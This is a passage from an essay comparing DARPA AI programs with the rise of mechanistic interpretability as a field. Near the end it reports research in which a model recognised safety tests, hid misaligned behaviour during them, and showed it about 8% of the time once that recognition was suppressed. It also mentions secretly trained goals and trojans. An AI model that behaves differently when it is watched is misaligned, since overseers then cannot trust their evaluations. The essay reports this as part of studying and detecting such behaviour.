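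Another DARPA program, Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED), faced a similar difficulty. Route Fifty's *Reverse-engineering deception-based attacks* (2020) reports that the program aimed to automatically identify the tools behind an attack. According to DARPA's *RED*, it covered both falsified media and attacks on machine learning. Researchers already studied these separately, as media forensics and adversarial machine learning, and RED gave most of them little reason to adopt one name for both.

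A rival term cannot be the whole explanation, however. Explainable AI had a strong rival in "interpretability" and spread anyway.

Awkward acronyms explain even less about why the names did not catch on. "SAIL-ON" is a strained acronym for a long title, but researchers could have used "open-world novelty" by itself. "Competency-aware machine learning" is hardly clumsier than "explainable artificial intelligence". In the Moment is probably the only program whose name was a serious handicap.

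The lack of a public test could explain why CAML's name did not catch on, since its teams at first worked on machines they had chosen themselves, but it does not explain the case of SAIL-ON, which had independent evaluation and led to tests that others could use. Nor was a common test necessary for Explainable AI, which spread after DARPA had given up its own. A public test can still help if it has a single score that researchers want to beat, as RobustBench did for adversarial robustness. SAIL-ON's tests ranged from board games to simulated physics, which suited its goal of a general theory but gave outsiders no single contest to enter.

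Explainable AI differs more clearly from the others in commercial and legal demand. Banks, hospitals and regulators were asking for explanations in 2016, and free tools soon let them produce some. In 2019 there was no comparable demand for "competency statements". Companies needed self-driving cars that could handle surprises, but they could meet that need without SAIL-ON's vocabulary. DARPA noted in the BAA that developers dealt with novelty by driving many miles and retraining.

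This is the best of the explanations, though it rests on one success and a handful of failures.

Bad timing may explain why the later programs' names did not catch on. DARPA announced ANSR and In the Moment a few months before November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared and drew much of the field toward language models. CAML and SAIL-ON had already been running for three years by then, long enough for their names to spread, since "explainable AI" had reached the press and other companies within a year of its announcement. Language models also made it more important for a system to detect its limits, and researchers studied this problem under names such as calibration and hallucination.

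DARPA may have added to the problem by giving related programs different names and technical approaches. Assured Autonomy (2017), ANSR (2022) and the new CLARA program (2026) all concern assurance for systems that learn. The speech programs also changed names, but they kept the same tester and error-rate metric, which gave researchers a stable shared focus.

### Success without a field

A defender of these programs could reply that DARPA exists to give the armed forces new technology. By that standard, a program has worked if a contractor builds a useful tool and the military adopts it, whatever academics call the subject.

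There is some evidence of such transfer. Aviation Today (2020) reported that BAE had delivered MindfuL, software that checks a machine learning system and detects when the system enters an environment it was not trained for. By 2022, Planer and Sierchio were planning to extend their approach to drone swarms. Chadwick, Chao and colleagues at two Navy laboratories matched SAIL-ON's types of novelty to military situations so they could test the program's agents in those situations (*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, 2023). The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, was also following CAML, according to its *CAML* (2023).

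The reply is fair as a standard for DARPA, but these examples are mostly deliveries and plans, which do not show that anyone in the armed forces relies on the results. Transfer also does less for AI safety than a field would. A tool may protect the system it was built for, but somebody has to keep finding its flaws and adapting it to new kinds of AI, and a contractor may stop when the contract ends.

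Methods and people can also move to the next program. Patrick Shafto, who managed In the Moment, went on to run AI Quantified (AIQ), and Kitware has worked on both. This keeps experience among DARPA's contractors even if the programs' names don't become known elsewhere.

### Programs too recent to judge

AIQ concerns the gap between AI systems' test scores and their performance in use. DARPA objects that evaluators quiz AI systems as if they were people, even though simply rewording a question might change the answer. The program's hypothesis is that combining mathematics with better measurement can guarantee what a system can do, and when and why it will fail.

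Existing mathematics offers a limited guarantee of this sort. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and an evaluator picked the questions at random from a large pool. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower limit for its accuracy on the whole pool, with 95% confidence:

0.90 − √(ln 20 / (2 × 1,000)) = 0.86

The 86% limit is guaranteed only for questions from the same pool, so it is not guaranteed to hold if users phrase their questions differently. DARPA wants guarantees that cover such cases, which will require assuming something about how the new questions relate to the old ones.

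NJIT's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* explains that some teams develop the theory while others evaluate models and test the theory at scale. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) says the company received $3.7 million to lead testing and build a toolkit called MAGNET. DARPA is also working with NIST, which could help the methods outlast the program, as NIST's involvement did for speech recognition. In *Combining theory and benchmarks*, a 2026 keynote at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, Shafto reviewed the first year and still described guaranteed performance as a goal.

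Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) addresses the security problem that GARD had studied mainly with datasets and simulations. SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, wants to know whether military AI can withstand an enemy in the field. DARPA argues that most demonstrations of weaknesses come from laboratories where researchers control the data and can see inside the model, so they may not predict what would happen in the field. SABER will test systems in operational exercises. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) limits the exercises to AI that classifies or detects things, which excludes language models. The exercises could produce more realistic evidence than a public benchmark, but outside researchers will find them much harder to repeat.

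DARPA called for proposals for Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) on February 10, 2026, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks CLARA concepts*. DARPA planned a feasibility study followed by a proof of concept, and later gave June 22 as the expected start (DARPA, 2026). Like ANSR, CLARA combines learning with logical reasoning. DARPA's *CLARA* criticizes the usual industry practice of attaching a reasoning component to a language model, because the result typically has weak assurance. CLARA teams are supposed to integrate learning and reasoning closely from the beginning.

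In DARPA's CLARA program, "assurance" means that people can verify a system and understand its reasoning through automated logical proofs, built from parts that experts have checked. A proof can show that a conclusion follows from its premises, but a learned component may still supply a false premise, and a long proof may be as hard for a user to follow as a neural network. Studies with users could show whether the proofs help. In *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026), a proposer asked whether teams should plan for such studies, and DARPA replied that it did not expect anyone except the independent testers to need the ethics approval that such studies require.

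## Mechanistic interpretability, a field named outside government

Mechanistic interpretability is close to explainable AI in subject, but its name came from a researcher rather than a call for proposals. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term around 2020 for attempts to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. The field is now central to AI safety research, so it offers a comparison with the areas DARPA tried to define.

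*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve a practical goal such as controlling it better. Mechanistic interpretability researchers study how a model solves a whole class of problems, whereas LIME and SHAP help explain individual decisions.

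### Reading a circuit

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied a network that recognizes images. It defined a "feature" as whatever a unit or combination of units responds to, and a "circuit" as a group of features and the weights that connect them. In one example, a unit that detects curves receives signals from simpler curve detectors across a five-by-five grid of positions, and the strong positive weights there form the shape of the curve.

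An invented three-by-three version shows how to read such weights:

output = max(0, sum over the nine squares of [weight × signal])

Suppose the curve passes through three of the nine squares. Those three have a weight of +1, and the other six have −1. The signal in a square is 1 if a simpler detector has found a piece of curve there and 0 otherwise. If there are pieces of curve in all three +1 squares and nowhere else, the output is 3. If there is a piece in one +1 square and in two −1 squares, the sum is 1 − 2 = −1, and the output is 0 because negative sums become 0. Someone who knows what the simpler detectors do can tell from the nine weights which curve the unit detects.

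Olah and his team checked their account of the real unit by generating images that excited it, looking at the photographs it responded to most, and rotating those photographs until the detector for the next angle responded instead. They also replaced the learned weights with weights they had set by hand, and the result behaved much like the original. This is good evidence for their account, because a wrong one would probably have produced a different detector. They could not rule out that the unit sometimes responds to something else.

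Other units were harder to explain. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two connected units each have five unrelated meanings, the weight between them may stand for 25 different relationships.

### How the name spread

Most researchers who interpreted image networks at the time used saliency maps to highlight the most important pixels. These maps were losing credibility, and Olah wanted a name that set circuit research apart from them. He wrote in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, his slides for a 2020 computer vision conference, that reverse-engineering a network "generally isn't what interpretability research aims to do".

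The OpenAI group published its work as a series of online articles and ran an open chat channel. The channel had more than 600 members by the time *Curve Circuits*, a later article in the series, came out. Some of the researchers then moved to Anthropic and turned to language models. One of their first findings there was that some pairs of components work together to continue a repeated pattern. Given "ABABA", one component locates an earlier "A" and the other attends to what followed it, so the model predicts "B".

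*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes the community that formed around mechanistic interpretability. Many members came from outside language research, or outside machine learning altogether, because they believed language models might threaten humanity's existence and that understanding the models could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the wider AI safety community opposed publishing at all, in case the findings helped others build more dangerous systems.

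Philanthropists and training programs did much of what an agency might have done. Charities associated with effective altruism, including Open Philanthropy, gave millions of dollars in research grants. From 2021, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program became a main way into the field for people without a machine learning background. By 2024 the field had a workshop at ICML and a workshop series in New England. But nobody set a common problem or appointed a neutral tester.

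By 2025 the field was well established. Sharkey's co-authors worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several universities and the startup Goodfire, and they wrote their review for another philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work in one branch alone, which applies simple interpretability tools to immediate safety problems. Companies also train newcomers. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented in *Circuits Updates* an improved way to read the concepts a model is using partway through its computation. The method came from a project in Anthropic's fellowship program.

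The name even appears in the final report on a government program, TrojAI. The report, by Reese and colleagues, has a section titled "A Mechanistic Interpretability View of Trojans".

### A method or a social circle

Saphra and Wiegreffe found that people use "mechanistic interpretability" to mean four different things:

- research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network
- any research that looks inside a model
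- research by members of the community that grew up around the term
- any research on interpreting AI, especially language models

The community drew its own boundaries inconsistently. Neel Nanda, one of its leading researchers, wrote a popular guide in 2022 that counted activation patching as mechanistic. In this technique, researchers copy internal signals from one run of a model into another to see whether the answer changes. Nanda credited it to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), by Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues, but classified that paper as not mechanistic. Jacob Andreas, who studies language models, suggested that the difference was "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network".

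Language researchers had particular reason to be annoyed, because they had been analyzing neural networks since at least 2016 and had held a popular workshop on the subject, BlackboxNLP, since 2018. When mechanistic researchers turned to language models, they adopted similar goals and methods, often without citing this work. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the workshop, complained that a mechanistic interpretability paper left out about five years of relevant research, including direct precedents and better baselines. Others accused mechanistic researchers of reinventing existing tools.

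Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older community, and some of their evidence comes from social media posts. But they also match older papers to newer ones method by method, and point out that popular guides to the mechanistic literature on language models start in 2021 or 2022. They put only part of the blame on the newcomers, since many of the older researchers did not know the forums existed, and the study of circuits in computer vision really was new.

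Missing the earlier work probably harmed the research. By 2019 language researchers had found that badly designed probes of a network's internal state could appear to extract more from random data than from a trained model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the problem persists, and that probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

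By 2024 many of the older researchers were using the name "mechanistic interpretability" themselves. Saphra and Wiegreffe offer a practical reason: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients." Government money encourages the same kind of relabelling, although here the money came mainly from charities and companies.

### Its relation to explainable AI

Wikipedia's *Mechanistic interpretability* places the field within explainable AI. Its founders saw more of a break between the two. DARPA had wanted explanations for end users, while Olah and colleagues were willing to spend thousands of hours on the parts of one network, whether or not an ordinary user could follow the result. They also objected that most interpretability research looked for simple explanations of a whole network's behavior.

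Sharkey and colleagues are more conciliatory, treating mechanistic work as one of three strands of interpretability, alongside methods that explain single decisions and the design of models that people can understand from the start. The founders' distinction has also weakened in practice, since mechanistic researchers now use some of the saliency methods that Olah wanted to leave behind.

Leading teams have moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team would focus on problems that bear more directly on safety. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which it judged largely by how accurately they reproduced a model's internal signals. In hindsight, the team could not tell what a better score meant. It learned more from tasks with a clear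 outcome, such as finding a goal that other researchers had secretly trained into a model.

Nanda and colleagues take their main example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior on the company's existing tests, partly because the model had become good at recognizing tests. Researchers compared its internal state on two contrasting prompts, used the difference to suppress that recognition, and then found misaligned behavior about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. Nanda and colleagues say that such work is not really mechanistic interpretability, and that they don't much care what their team is called.

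Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team now favors research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss signs of trouble. The team also investigates why models have misbehaved, including in real cyberattacks. By asking what drove a particular action, the team moves back toward the question that LIME and SHAP addressed, now with a better view of the model's internals.

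### The five tests

Mechanistic interpretability does well on the first three tests. Academics with their own careers and venues use the name, the field has workshops and company teams, and outsiders work on its problems. For example, after Anthropic published promising results with sparse autoencoders in 2023, about ten follow-up studies appeared within a year.

The fourth test, whether the work continues after its funding ends, is undecided. No single funder supports the whole field, but much of its money comes from AI companies and from donors worried about catastrophic risk. Saphra and Wiegreffe expect some people and funding to leave if the AI safety community loses interest, and other people to continue out of curiosity.

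The fifth test gives a mixed result. Similar research on language models was already growing before the community arrived, so much of it would have happened anyway. The systematic tracing of circuits in image networks is better evidence that the community produced new work. The community also brought in many people who might never have joined a language research group.

### Network dissection and DARPA's money

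Mechanistic interpretability got its name outside government, but its early work overlaps with DARPA's Explainable AI program. Sharkey and colleagues count network dissection among the field's early work, and DARPA's managers list it among the techniques that Explainable AI teams explored.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced it as an automatic way to label the units of an image network. They collected pictures with labels for nearly 1,200 concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they found the image regions that produced its strongest responses, the top 0.5%, and compared these with the labelled regions:

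overlap score = area in both regions / area in either region

If a unit responds strongly to 100 pixels, lamps cover 80, and 60 pixels are in both regions, the combined area is 120 pixels and the score is 60 / 120 = 0.5. The researchers called a unit a detector if its score was above 0.04. This threshold is low, but they say that changing it did not alter how networks ranked against each other. Among the units that people could interpret in the highest layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people.

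They also tested whether single units were the right thing to study. When they randomly mixed the signals of a layer's units without losing any information, the number of distinct concepts they could detect fell by 80%. The concepts therefore matched individual units much better than arbitrary combinations of units.

DARPA helped the developers of network dissection continue their work, but it did not fund the original invention. The first paper came out in April 2017, a month before work on Explainable AI began, and its acknowledgments list the National Science Foundation, a Defense Department fellowship and several companies. An extended version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), acknowledges an Explainable AI contract, as does *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020).

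Bau was a doctoral student at MIT when the extended paper appeared. He later moved to Northeastern University, helped organize the New England workshops on mechanistic interpretability, and became one of Sharkey's co-authors. His 2022 paper with Meng, which Nanda credited with activation patching, acknowledges an alignment grant from Open Philanthropy and money from two DARPA programs, Explainable AI and SAIL-ON. Belinkov, who complained about neglected research, also co-wrote it. Other researchers had already applied the technique to neural networks in 2020, and the paper popularized it.

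Some researchers have also returned to studying single units, after years when much of the field considered them too tangled to study directly. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that design faults in the early image network, along with weak tools, caused much of the apparent tangle. With ordinary design improvements, 99 to 100% of the units in the network's last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about language models in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Both works come from Goodfire, and Cammarata presents the broader claim as a working hypothesis. If it holds up, single units, which Bau's team studied in 2017, were a better choice than many later researchers thought.

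### How far the comparison goes

Mechanistic interpretability shows that a field of this kind can form without the government creating a category for it. Researchers named the field and chose its first problems, and charities and companies funded much of its growth.

Government categories may still be useful, even though mechanistic interpretability was named outside government. The community formed at least three years after DARPA's announcement, when explaining neural networks was already a respectable subject, and DARPA's program may have helped make it one. The field also had advantages that an agency cannot count on, including companies with large models to study and donors who considered the problem urgent. A neglected danger without such backers might still need a government program.

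Bau's career is only one example, but it shows another way a program can matter. DARPA's program supported part of his training and helped pay for papers that the new field adopted. He had started on network dissection without DARPA and, judging by the other sponsors listed in his papers, probably had enough funding to continue without it. One could find out how common this was by tracing the students on all eleven DARPA teams and checking the acknowledgments of the papers that mechanistic researchers cite most. Counting only people who use the name "explainable AI" would miss researchers like Bau, who now work under another name.
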